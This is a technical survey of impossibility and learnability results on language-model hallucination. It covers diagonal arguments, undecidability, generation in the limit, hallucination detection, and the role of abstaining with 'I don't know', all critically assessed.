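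Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that takes any string of text and always halts with one output string. The model trains on correct examples of a "ground truth" function f, which assigns exactly one correct output to each input. It hallucinates if, no matter how many examples it has seen, its output still differs from f's on at least one input.

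Their proof uses a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models down the side of a table and the inputs along the top, and fill in every model's answer. Then define the true answer to input i as something other than model i's answer. Here the answers are numbers, and each true answer is the number on the diagonal plus 1:

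| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 3 | **1** |
| True answer | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Model 1 is wrong on input 1, model 2 on input 2 and model 3 on input 3, though each gets at least one other input right. The table can include infinitely many models and inputs, and every model in it will still be wrong on at least one input.

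More training doesn't help, because the list includes each model at every stage of its training. Xu and colleagues order the list so that a model trained on the first j inputs is in row j + 1 or later. The diagonal question in that row comes after all the model's training examples, so the researchers can still choose a true answer that contradicts the model. The true answers therefore depend on the models' outputs.

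### What the three theorems cover

Xu and colleagues state three versions of the result:

- Theorem 1 takes any list of models that a program can generate. Some computable truth exists on which every model in the list, at every stage of training, errs at least once.
- Theorem 2 extends this to infinitely many errors. The true answer to input i now differs from the answers of all the first i models, so model 5 is wrong on input 5 and on every later input.
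- Theorem 3 takes any single computable model. Some computable truth exists on which that model errs infinitely often at every stage of training. The truth may be a different one for each model.

The first two theorems apply to all models that answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues say this includes every existing language model.

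A computable truth is by definition the output of some program, and that program never errs on it, so none of the three supplies a computable truth that defeats every program. In the table, a program that reads the diagonal and adds 1 would be right every time, but it isn't on the list. For the same reason, the single truth that Suzuki and colleagues use against all computable models must be uncomputable.

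Xu and colleagues give a positive theorem in an appendix. If a program can list the possible truths, some model can learn whichever one is actual from a finite number of examples and make no errors afterwards. The classic method is to adopt the first truth on the list that fits all the examples so far. Each earlier truth disagrees with the actual one somewhere, so suitable examples will eliminate them all, although the model may never be able to detect this. The negative theorems thus describe a learner that must handle every computable truth, which is similar to Wolpert's average over all possible worlds.

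In one of their examples, an unknown rule ranks all strings, and the model receives every comparison among the first 2n of them. It must then predict which of two new strings ranks higher. These comparisons are consistent with either order, so the proof uses a rule that ranks the two strings in the opposite order to the model's prediction.

### Whether "I don't know" counts as an error

Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is a wrong output unless it is exactly the output f specifies. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Xu and colleagues write that "if an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate". Under the rules for part of their experiment on rankings, a model that replied "unknown" to every question would have counted as successful, though none of the models they tested did so.

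If abstaining does not count as an error, a weaker result still holds: once a model answers a single question outside its training data, some possible truth makes that answer wrong. This holds only if no possible truth has been ruled out in advance. Rivest and Sloan's reliable learners avoid the result by starting from a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. Whether a system that may abstain must err on some input therefore depends on how much its designers know about the truth beforehand.

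### Problems that take too long to solve

Xu and colleagues also name specific problems on which a polynomial-time model must fail. One is listing all 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes exponential time just to write out. Another is deciding whether statements in Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition and order but no multiplication, are true. Any correct method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Neither result depends on an unproven assumption.

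The results for three other problems depend on the unproven but widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. One of the three is subset sum, which asks whether some of the integers in a given set add up to a given total.

Even the unconditional results apply only to the worst case and to models with a fixed polynomial time limit. They do not cover a model that can run longer or pass the problem to a specialized solver.

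The experiments that Xu and colleagues ran between December 2023 and May 2024 do not really test their theory, because the models' failures must have had other causes. The best models listed all the six-letter strings of a's and b's but failed at seven letters, where the full list has 128 strings and 896 letters. That is far too short for exponential growth to be the obstacle. All five models also failed to return the fifth character of a 256-character string, a task that Xu and colleagues class as learnable.

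### The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

A truth built to contradict a list of models is artificial, but computability theory also has natural examples. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The right answers are fixed before anyone builds a model. A chatbot that must reply "yes" or "no" to all such questions gets infinitely many wrong, because a lookup table could correct a finite number of errors, producing the program Turing proved impossible.

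Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that every stage of a language model's work, from compiling the training data to retrieving facts and generating text, has a non-zero probability of hallucination. They base this on the halting problem, two related undecidable problems and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. They also argue that no fact-checking mechanism can reduce the probability to zero.

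The halting problem implies that every computable model errs on some questions about arbitrary programs, but it doesn't imply errors at every stage. A program can look up an entry in a finite database without error, and the lookup always finishes. A chatbot with a limit on the length of its replies also always stops, so anyone can learn its output by running it with the same random numbers. Undecidability also doesn't determine the probability of an error, since a chatbot that never receives the hard questions never gets them wrong.

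Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. This does not force the system to prove anything false. If the axioms are true, a program that outputs only what it can prove from them will never output a falsehood, though it leaves some questions unanswered. A program can similarly avoid errors on the halting problem by running the code in question for a million steps, answering "it stops" if the code stops, and otherwise answering "I don't know".

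According to Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Banerjee and colleagues use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that a model cannot verify its responses because its training set is incomplete. But a training set is incomplete simply because it is finite, and Gödel's theorem isn't needed to show that. Banerjee and colleagues also count incomplete answers as hallucinations, such as an answer that gives a single cause of the First World War. This broad definition makes hallucination harder to avoid.

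Some questions with no provable answer still have a correct reply. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. A model can correctly reply that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

### The oracle escape

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) arranges the barriers in a hierarchy based on diagonalization, uncomputability and information theory. It proposes to avoid them through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The paper models such a system as an oracle machine, a program that can consult a source of answers to questions no program could settle by itself, and proves that the barriers do not apply to this machine.

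The proof depends on treating the document store as an oracle. An actual search engine is a program with a finite collection of documents, so it and the model together form a larger computable system, to which Theorem 3 also applies. Retrieval helps with questions whose answers are in the documents, but it does not change what is computable. Even a system with an oracle for the halting problem could not solve the harder problem of whether programs that consult the oracle will stop.

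Wang and colleagues also recommend matching a task's complexity to the computing power of the system that performs it, which is sensible advice with or without an oracle.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) remark in a footnote that the inevitability of hallucination follows trivially from classical computability theory. They study errors on problems that a program can solve. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 as quickly as possible from two treatments with dosage rates a₁ and a₂. The solution is to use only the treatment with the higher rate.

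The same rate can be described in many ways, such as "1/2", "0.5" or a computer program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. If each problem comes in one fixed wording, some program solves them all. But Bastounis and colleagues prove that any program that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, regardless of its speed or memory.

We can build a question that defeats such a program. In this question, a₁ is 1/2, and a second program describes a₂ by printing approximations to 1/2 while it simulates the AI on the same question. When the simulated AI chooses a treatment, the second program adjusts a₂ slightly up or down to make that choice wrong. The AI cannot avoid the error by waiting for the adjustment, because only its own choice triggers the adjustment.

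The questions on which a model fails can be extremely long. Bastounis and colleagues show that there are N such questions, each no longer than the model's program plus about 3,300 characters and the logarithm of N. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, this limit is roughly 140 billion characters. Shorter failing questions also exist, but the result by itself implies little about questions people would type.

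They also prove that no checker, even one that uses random numbers, can detect these errors with better than even odds on every input. However, a program can avoid the errors if it is allowed to abstain. Given a question in any wording and a time limit, it either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or says "I don't know". In the dosage example, it can compute both rates more and more precisely until they differ, and abstain if time runs out first.

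With a long enough limit, this program solves every problem that has a single right answer. It always abstains on the one problem in the collection that has several, which in the dosage example is the case where the rates are equal. Being allowed to abstain lets a program give useful answers and never state anything false on problems where a program that always answers must fail.

### Impossibility from an accounting rule

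Karpowicz starts from economics instead of computability. The theorem treats a model's answer as the outcome of an auction among its internal components, such as the attention heads with which a transformer picks out relevant earlier tokens. It lists four requirements:

- Truthfulness: each component does best by reporting its knowledge accurately.
- Information conservation: the components' contributions add up to exactly zero.
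- Revelation: every component with relevant knowledge has a reason to contribute it.
- Optimality: the response is as close to the truth as the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz argues that no model can meet all four on a question where at least two components disagree about something relevant. One proof assumes that the components' knowledge is independent and uses the Green–Laffont theorem from auction theory. Under that theorem, truthful reporting and an optimal outcome determine the form of the payments. Karpowicz shows that the payments add up to more than zero in some cases.

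A second proof drops the independence assumption. The components state probabilities, the model averages them, and a scoring rule such as the logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer measures each contribution. Suppose two equally weighted components give the right answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and

ln 0.5 − ½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ≈ −0.69 + 1.20 = 0.51

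The contributions therefore sum to a value 0.51 away from zero. Karpowicz interprets such a gap as excess confidence, but here the average is less confident than either component. The gap appears whenever the components give the actual answer different probabilities, whether or not the model outputs something false. The result depends entirely on the zero-sum requirement, which a model can violate without fabricating anything.

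Karpowicz's own example supports this reading. A user asks about the outcome of trade negotiations, and the model has information that they took place but not about their result. The model could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that the outcome is unknown to it. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that it may seem irritating and unsatisfying.

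### Whether finiteness is enough

In the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (September 2026) tries to derive a limit from finiteness alone. The draft's "finite coverage principle" concerns a mechanism that acts on an input only if the input matches one of a finite number of patterns. The mechanism cannot act on an input that matches none of them, and repeating its operations never changes this.

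The principle assumes that some input is unmatched, but a finite system does not necessarily have such an input. The single pattern "0 + x" matches infinitely many expressions. A program that looks only at the last digit correctly sorts every whole number into odd or even, so a finite system can be reliable on infinitely many inputs.

Buono applies the framework to language models by treating the model as a lookup table with one rule for every text that leaves room for another token in the context window. Even if an input matched no rule, the model would take no action rather than give a false answer. Buono acknowledges that the principle reinterprets the theorems of Turing and Gödel rather than deriving them.

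### Infinitely many errors with a negligible probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains the errors of actual models. They let each question have several acceptable answers. They assume that every training answer is acceptable and that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions the model is later asked.

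Under these conditions, they prove that a single training algorithm works for every truth, computable or not, and every distribution of questions. For any ε and δ above zero, some number of training examples is enough to bring the probability of hallucination below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples.

The algorithm in the proof is deliberately crude. It memorizes the training answers and returns an empty string for any other question. Its error rate is therefore at most the missing mass of questions, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Take again the endless list of questions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After m examples, the expected probability that the next question is new is

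Σ 2⁻ⁱ (1 − 2⁻ⁱ)ᵐ ≈ 1.44/m

This comes to about 0.14 percent after 1,000 examples and 0.00014 percent after a million. In both cases the program has memorized only finitely many answers and fails on infinitely many questions, as the diagonal argument implies. If an empty reply counts as abstaining, the program never fabricates.

If questions are written in an alphabet of 27 characters and 99.5 percent of them are at most ten characters long, the proof requires about 45 billion billion examples to guarantee an error rate below 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, without assumptions about the truth, the amount of data any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They offer the theorem to rebut the practical importance of the diagonal argument, not to estimate how much data real models need. The rebuttal succeeds because the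 theorem shows that errors on infinitely many inputs do not imply a minimum error rate.

The guarantee no longer holds when the questions in use come from a different distribution. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes this kind of objection. It argues that a learner in an open-ended environment will sometimes generalize wrongly, as people do, though it accepts that extra data or cautious abstention may control hallucination in a more restricted setting. An attacker can also look for failures, and someone who has the model's code can write out the failing questions that Bastounis and colleagues describe, so a set of inputs with negligible probability in ordinary use can matter a great deal.

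### How much of the every-input claim is proved

Any computable system that must answer every question will err on some input if the questions include an undecidable problem, such as the halting problem. The proof requires no unproved assumptions. A system can avoid error on some narrower tasks, such as telling odd numbers from even ones, or by abstaining. The program with a time limit shows that a system that abstains can still be useful.

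A proof that every computable model errs on some input does not establish how often a model errs in use. That rate depends on how often users ask questions the system gets wrong, which computability theory cannot determine. The theory also does not explain the most familiar fabrications, such as invented birthdays. The birthdays of everyone who has ever lived form a finite list, so a lookup table containing all of them is computable. A model invents a birthday because its training data lacked the date or because it failed to retain it.

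The claim about confidence has weaker support, because the proofs that a model must err either require it to answer every question or count "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

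## Learning from valid examples alone, and the price of breadth, 2018 to 2026

Pretraining gives a model a large body of text but no list of falsehoods to avoid. A learner that sees only valid examples can always avoid errors by repeating them, so the difficulty is producing new outputs that are also valid. Since 2018, theorists have studied how wide a range of new outputs such a learner can produce without error, and how much it helps to tell the learner which outputs are wrong.

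### Checking outputs during training

Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, studied models too limited to match their source. In one of their examples, the training text mixes poems by four-year-olds with papers from a leading mathematics journal. A model fitted to this text might write convincing poems, but also papers with the right style and no valid proofs. It would do better to write only poems, but nothing in the training text shows that its proofs are wrong.

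They therefore let the learner submit outputs to a checker, such as a person or a compiler, that marks each one valid or invalid. The learner must find a model that almost never produces invalid outputs and that fits the data nearly as well as the best fully valid model in a given family.

Requiring the learner to pick its model from that family can require far more checks. Suppose each candidate model outputs 0 half the time and otherwise outputs a fixed positive number unique to that model. The training data contain only zeros, and the checker accepts 0 and only one positive number. To find the one valid candidate, the learner may have to check nearly all the positive numbers. A learner that can go outside the family can output 0 every time, which is valid and fits the data perfectly.

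Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner that must pick from the family can need a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. If the learner can go outside the family, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles it. Their method fits the best candidate that avoids all known errors, has the checker mark a batch of its outputs, adds the invalid ones to the known errors and fits again. If no candidate passes after a set number of rounds, the method picks one of them at random and replaces any of its outputs that no later candidate could produce with a known valid one.

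*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) shows that far fewer checks are enough if every model that fits the data well already produces valid outputs at least a fixed share of the time. Current language models are probably closer to this case.

### Learning without a checker

Without a checker, the learner needs some prior knowledge of what can be true. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) proves this with two candidate models. One generates numbers evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other between 0.5 and 1. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is valid, along with a large but finite set of scattered numbers in the upper half. In the other, the halves are reversed. In both worlds, all the training data are valid and come equally from the two halves.

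Until a number repeats, the data look the same in both worlds. A learner that must choose one of the two models therefore chooses wrongly with probability more than one third in at least one of the worlds. Everything it generates is then invalid, although the other model would have made no errors. Repeats are unlikely only if the scattered set is much larger than the square of the sample size. The theorem shows that no single sample size is enough in every world, but in any particular world, a learner with enough data could eventually tell which model is right.

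Wu and colleagues make learning possible again by restricting which sets of facts are allowed. They measure the restriction by the VC dimension of the allowed sets, which is the size of the largest group of statements that can be true or false in every combination. If this dimension is a finite number d and the learner may output any distribution, the learner can keep its hallucination rate below ε with a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε. It considers every allowed set of facts that fits the sample and picks the most informative distribution whose hallucination rate would be below ε under all of them. With high probability, this distribution is at least as informative as the source, measured by either entropy or the share of outputs that are new.

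If the facts follow a pattern, d can be small. For the birthdays of a million people, d is a million, because any assignment of birthdays to people could be right. An error rate of 1 percent would then require on the order of 100 million examples. A sample that large would contain nearly every birthday that appears in the source with any frequency, so the theorem is little help with arbitrary facts.

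A learner that must choose from a fixed family of models also needs informative training data. Suppose two lists of 100 statements share one statement. Every statement in the first list is true, the shared statement is the only true one in the second, and the training data only repeats the shared statement. If the learner must pick a model that samples uniformly from one of the lists, it cannot tell from the data which list to pick. If it picks the second, 99 percent of its outputs are false.

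### Identifying a language in the limit

In 1967, Mark Gold introduced a model for studying whether a learner eventually succeeds, without regard to probabilities or sample sizes. In this model, a language is any set of valid strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list that the learner knows, then shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each string, the learner guesses the language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on.

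Consider this list, with numbers as the strings:

- W contains every positive whole number.
- T₀ contains only the multiples of ten.
- T₁ contains the multiples of ten and 1, T₂ contains the multiples of ten, 1 and 2, and so on, adding the remaining numbers in order.

No learner can identify every language on the list. The adversary shows multiples of ten until the learner guesses T₀, which it must eventually do in case T₀ is the answer. The adversary then shows 1, followed by more multiples of ten until the learner guesses T₁, then shows 2, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it has failed on that language. If it makes them all, the adversary ends up showing every number, so the language is W, but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

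In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly when identification is possible. In the version given by *Flood and Harvest* (2026), every language L on the list must have a finite "tell-tale" subset such that no other language on the list contains the tell-tale and is a proper subset of L. For T₂, the numbers 1 and 2 are a tell-tale. W has none, because any finite set of numbers fits inside some Tₖ. Without W, the learner could identify every language on the list.

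### Generating in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) kept the adversary but changed the learner's task. The learner must output a string from the language that the adversary has not yet shown, rather than name the language. It generates in the limit if all its outputs are valid from some point on. The paper proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

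An obvious method is to generate from the first language that fits everything shown so far. With the order W, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, this method never leaves W, because W always fits. If the language is really T₁, the method can make errors forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by preferring smaller languages. At step t, it does the following:

1. Take the first t languages on the list and discard any that lack a string shown so far.
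2. Among the rest, keep each language that is a subset of all the remaining languages before it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call these languages critical.
3. From the last critical language, output the lowest number that the adversary has not shown.

Suppose the language is T₁ and the adversary shows 1, 10, 20 and 30:

| Step | Number shown | Languages that fit | Last critical language | Output |
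|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | W | W | 2 (invalid) |
| 2 | 10 | W | W | 2 (invalid) |
| 3 | 20 | W, T₁ | T₁ | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | W, T₁, T₂ | T₁ | 40 |

At step 4, T₂ fits but is not a subset of T₁, so the algorithm ignores it. Every output from step 3 on is valid.

The same reasoning works for any countable list. The true language appears somewhere on the list. Any earlier language that lacks a string from the true language drops out once the adversary shows that string. The earlier languages that remain all contain the true language, which therefore becomes critical and stays critical. Each critical language is a subset of the critical ones before it, so the last one is either the true language or a subset of it. Generating from it is safe even though the algorithm may never identify the true language.

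There may be no program that can test whether one infinite language is a subset of another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a second version of their algorithm that only checks whether particular strings belong to particular languages, and compares longer and longer initial portions of the languages.

### Why full breadth fails

The algorithm stays valid by generating from a possibly small subset of the language. If the language is W and the adversary counts up from 1, the algorithm outputs only multiples of ten from step 20 on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture, and ask whether another algorithm could be both valid and broad.

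Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that the answer is no for most collections. They define a generator as having breadth if its possible outputs eventually include every valid string outside the sample. Gold's argument rules this out for the list above. The adversary shows multiples of ten until the generator's possible outputs are exactly the remaining multiples of ten. It then shows 1 and continues with multiples of ten until this happens again, then shows 2, and so on. It eventually shows every number, so the language is W, but infinitely often the generator could produce almost nothing except multiples of ten.

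In general, a valid generator with breadth would make identification possible, because a learner could compare the generator's possible outputs with each language on the list. So no such generator can exist for a collection that fails Angluin's condition. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this for generators where a program can tell whether a given string is a possible output, including all generators that write one token at a time. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, then constructed a collection for which no generator of any kind can be valid and have breadth.

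Kalavasis and colleagues also tried letting the generator omit any finite number of valid strings, or make some errors as long as its output set is closer to the true language than to any other on the list. Neither change helps if the generator must eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs.

The theorem concerns which outputs are possible, not how probable they are. A language model that gives every string positive probability has full breadth but counts as invalid, however rarely it produces a falsehood. A model that only repeats its training sample never errs but lacks breadth, because it always omits infinitely many strings, even though their total probability shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate, so it does not support the rate claim.

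### What negative examples add

A learner can achieve breadth for every countable collection if it also sees strings labelled invalid. It can then use the method behind Xu and colleagues' positive theorem and adopt the first language on the list that fits all the examples so far. This works because invalid examples rule out languages that wrongly include them. In the example, learning that 2 is invalid rules out W immediately, which no number of valid examples could do. Once the learner has identified the language, it can generate all of it.

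Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. The theorem gives good reason to expect feedback to help, but it assumes that every string eventually receives a correct label. Human raters label a tiny share of possible outputs and sometimes make mistakes. A few labels can be enough when each one rules out many possible languages. They help much less with arbitrary facts, because learning that one birthday is wrong leaves 364 other dates for that person and provides no information about anyone else.

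### Covering half of a language

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei replaced full breadth with density, the share of the true language that a generator eventually outputs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) explains how density is measured. The strings of the language are put in order, and the density is the lowest value that the share of the first n strings the generator ever outputs keeps returning to as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that reaches a density of at least 1/2 for every countable collection while making only finitely many errors.

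No algorithm can guarantee more, because the generator is not allowed to output strings that the adversary has already shown. Even if the generator knew that the language was W, the adversary could limit it to half the numbers by nearly always showing the lowest number that neither side had named.

A simple rule reaches this optimum for the list of W and the Tₖ. Each time the adversary shows a new number that is not a multiple of ten, the generator outputs the lowest number that neither side has named. Otherwise it outputs the lowest unnamed multiple of ten. If the language is Tₖ, the adversary has only k such numbers to show, so the generator makes at most k errors. If the language is W, the adversary has infinitely many to show, and the generator eventually names at least half of all numbers. A generator can thus be much broader than Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm if it is allowed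 a finite number of extra errors.

### Collections that force a minimum error rate

Panigrahi and colleagues allow the generator to make errors forever and ask how low its long-run error rate can be. For countable collections the rate can always be zero, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making errors. That guarantee does not extend to uncountable collections, which are too large to list.

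In one of their examples, the strings sit on the nodes of an endlessly branching tree. Each node at level n holds n strings, counting the root as level 1, and a language consists of all the strings along one path from the root. Once the adversary shows a string from some node, every other string on that node is a safe output. When the adversary has shown every string on the node, the generator must guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can always make the guess wrong. An adversary that works down the path node by node has shown 5,050 strings after 100 nodes and 500,500 after 1,000. One error per node gives error rates of about 2 percent and 0.2 percent, and the rate continues to fall toward zero even though the errors never stop.

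For any error rate above zero and up to 100 percent, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection on which that is the lowest achievable rate. They do this by changing the number of safe strings on each node. They also separate collections by the combination of error rate and density. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) studies similar trade-offs using precision and recall.

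These minimum error rates can be calculated, as the rate claim requires, but they depend on having uncountably many possible truths. If every possible truth has a finite description, the collection is countable and the minimum is zero. Arbitrary facts can produce an uncountable collection. For example, each person on an endless list could have any of 365 birthdays. A generator that must keep stating birthdays it has not seen can be wrong every time, because the adversary can always choose a different date. As in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, errors are unavoidable because one person's birthday gives no information about another's. But Kalai and Vempala's model may repeat training facts, while this game forbids both repetition and abstention.

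### Automatic detection of hallucinations

Detecting hallucinations is not necessarily easier than avoiding them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) give a detector valid strings one at a time and let it check whether the model under test can produce any particular string. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model can produce any invalid string. They prove this is possible for exactly those collections of languages in which a learner can identify the language.

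One direction of the proof is simple, because a detector that has identified the true language can compare the model's outputs with it, string by string. For the other direction, a learner with a working detector can run it on each language on the list as if that language were a model. As the adversary shows more valid strings, the learner rules out languages that lack one of them, and the detector eventually flags languages that contain invalid strings. The first language on the list that survives both tests is the true one.

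A detector for the list above would therefore fail on some model, such as one that can output every number. This model never errs if the language is W, but it can produce infinitely many invalid numbers if the language is some Tₖ. The detector can never tell which is the case from valid examples alone.

With labelled errors, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector reports no hallucination until it sees a labelled error that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues, like Kalavasis and colleagues, see this as an argument for human feedback. They leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong ones.

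The impossibility result applies to judging a model's entire output set, which may be infinite. Judging a single statement in the limit is easy, even without labelled errors. A detector can label the statement invalid until it appears among the valid examples. This detector is eventually right about every statement, but at any given time it rejects every valid statement it hasn't yet seen.

The result also does not distinguish a model with one rare error from a model that errs constantly. Estimating an error rate is much easier if someone can check outputs. If an expert checks 300 random outputs and finds no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the model's error rate is below about 1 percent. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that only have to determine whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

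### Sample size and confidence

Success in the limit can come arbitrarily late. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) points out that the step after which all outputs are valid may depend on both the language and the order of the examples. For any finite list of languages, though, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of distinct examples is enough, whichever language on the list is used and whatever the order. Longer lists may require more examples, and for an infinite list there may be no such number.

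Kalavasis and colleagues showed that after n random examples, the probability that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can still produce something invalid is at most C·exp(−cn). The constants C and c depend on the unknown source, so nobody can work out from the theorem how many examples are enough. With C = 1, the bound falls to 1 percent after about 46 examples if c is 0.1, but only after about 4.6 million if c is one in a million.

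The original game also sets no limit on the generator's memory. According to *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal results in this field, three languages are enough to defeat a generator that remembers only its previous guess. That example comes from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026).

The generator also receives no signal that its errors have stopped. Some outputs are still certain to be valid. Every language on the list above contains the multiples of ten, so 40 is valid whichever language is the true one. Rivest and Sloan's learners use the same unanimity rule to decide when to answer.

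Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe a collection in which unanimity never helps. Each language consists of an endless arithmetic progression, such as 100, 110, 120, ..., plus any finite set of other integers. A good rule is to continue the pattern set by the two largest numbers shown, so if the adversary has shown 3, 8, 100 and 110, the generator outputs 120. Once the adversary has shown all the extra numbers and enough of the progression, this rule is always right. But no output is ever certain to be valid, because all the numbers shown so far could be extras, and the progression could start beyond any number the generator might choose.

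On this collection, a generator that abstains until its output is certain to be valid will abstain forever. One that continues the pattern makes only finitely many errors, but it can never determine that it has made its last. Requiring certainty therefore has a real drawback, but this does not establish the confidence claim, because a generator could output 120 and label it a guess. The rules of the game have no way to represent that label.

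## Generation reduced to classification, and the option to abstain, 2025 to 2026

The theory of generation in the limit does not allow a model to answer "I don't know". In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues released a theory that counts this reply as a valid output. *Nature* published the revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that pretraining leads to fabrication for statistical reasons, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards developers for leaving it in place.

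### Every language model is also a classifier

A language model gives every possible output a probability, so an output can be classified as valid if its probability is above some threshold and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but false outputs. For a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364.

They then imagine testing this classifier. Half the test items come from the source, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are false outputs picked uniformly at random. Their Theorem 1 holds for any such source and any model:

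error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − gap

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false output, and |V| is the number of valid outputs. The gap measures miscalibration. It is the difference between q(T) and p(T), the probabilities that the model and the source, respectively, give to the set T of outputs above the threshold. When the model answers questions, |V| is the largest number of valid replies to any question and |E| is the smallest number of false ones.

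For birthdays, the valid replies are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. If the classification error is 0.10 and the gap is 0.01, then

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01 ≈ 0.18

A classification error of 0.10 could arise if the model has learned the answers to 80 percent of the questions and, for each of the rest, spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the right date for 20 percent of the questions. Real answers make up half the test, so the classification error is 0.10. This model has no gap, so by the theorem its error rate must be at least 19.5 percent. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent.

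### The proof above and below the threshold

The classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and the proof counts them separately.

Above the threshold, the mistakes are false outputs that the classifier accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half the test consists of random false outputs. The model generates each one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test, so the model's error rate above the threshold is at least twice the classification error there.

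Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid outputs it rejects. If the source produces these with total probability m, they make up m/2 of the test. The source makes no errors, so it produces nothing else below the threshold. The model's total probability there differs from the source's by at most the gap, so it is at least m − gap. At most |V| of the outputs below the threshold are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid outputs have total probability at most |V|/|E|. False outputs therefore have total probability at least m − |V|/|E| − gap. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

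The proof does not depend on transformers or on writing one word at a time. But the theorem only converts one of a model's error rates into another. To get a number from it, someone must first show that the model is a poor classifier.

### Why a model that always abstains is allowed

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which might seem to contradict the theorem. Suppose the training data answer each birthday question with the right date 90 percent of the time and with "I don't know" the other 10 percent. The classifier based on this model accepts "I don't know" and rejects every date, including the right dates, which make up 45 percent of the test. Twice the classification error is therefore 0.90.

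The gap cancels this. "I don't know" is the only output above the threshold, and the model gives it a probability of 1, compared with 0.10 in the source. The gap is therefore 0.90, which equals the share of questions answered in the data. The bound is slightly below zero, so the theorem permits a model with no errors.

Like Kalai and Vempala's bound, this one also permits a much more useful model, which answers the 80 percent of questions it has learned and declines the rest. If the source always answers, twice the classification error is 0.20, but the gap is also 0.20.

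Pretraining pushes against both of these models, because it tends to close the gap. To see why, multiply the probability of every output above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that

slope of the cross-entropy at s = 1 is q(T) − p(T)

The gap is the size of this slope. If the model gives the outputs in T too much probability, a slightly smaller s lowers the loss, and if it gives them too little, a slightly larger s does. If a model answers "I don't know" 99 percent of the time but that answer makes up only 10 percent of the data, the best choice of s lowers its loss by about 3.8 nats per question, so training is unlikely to leave the model unchanged.

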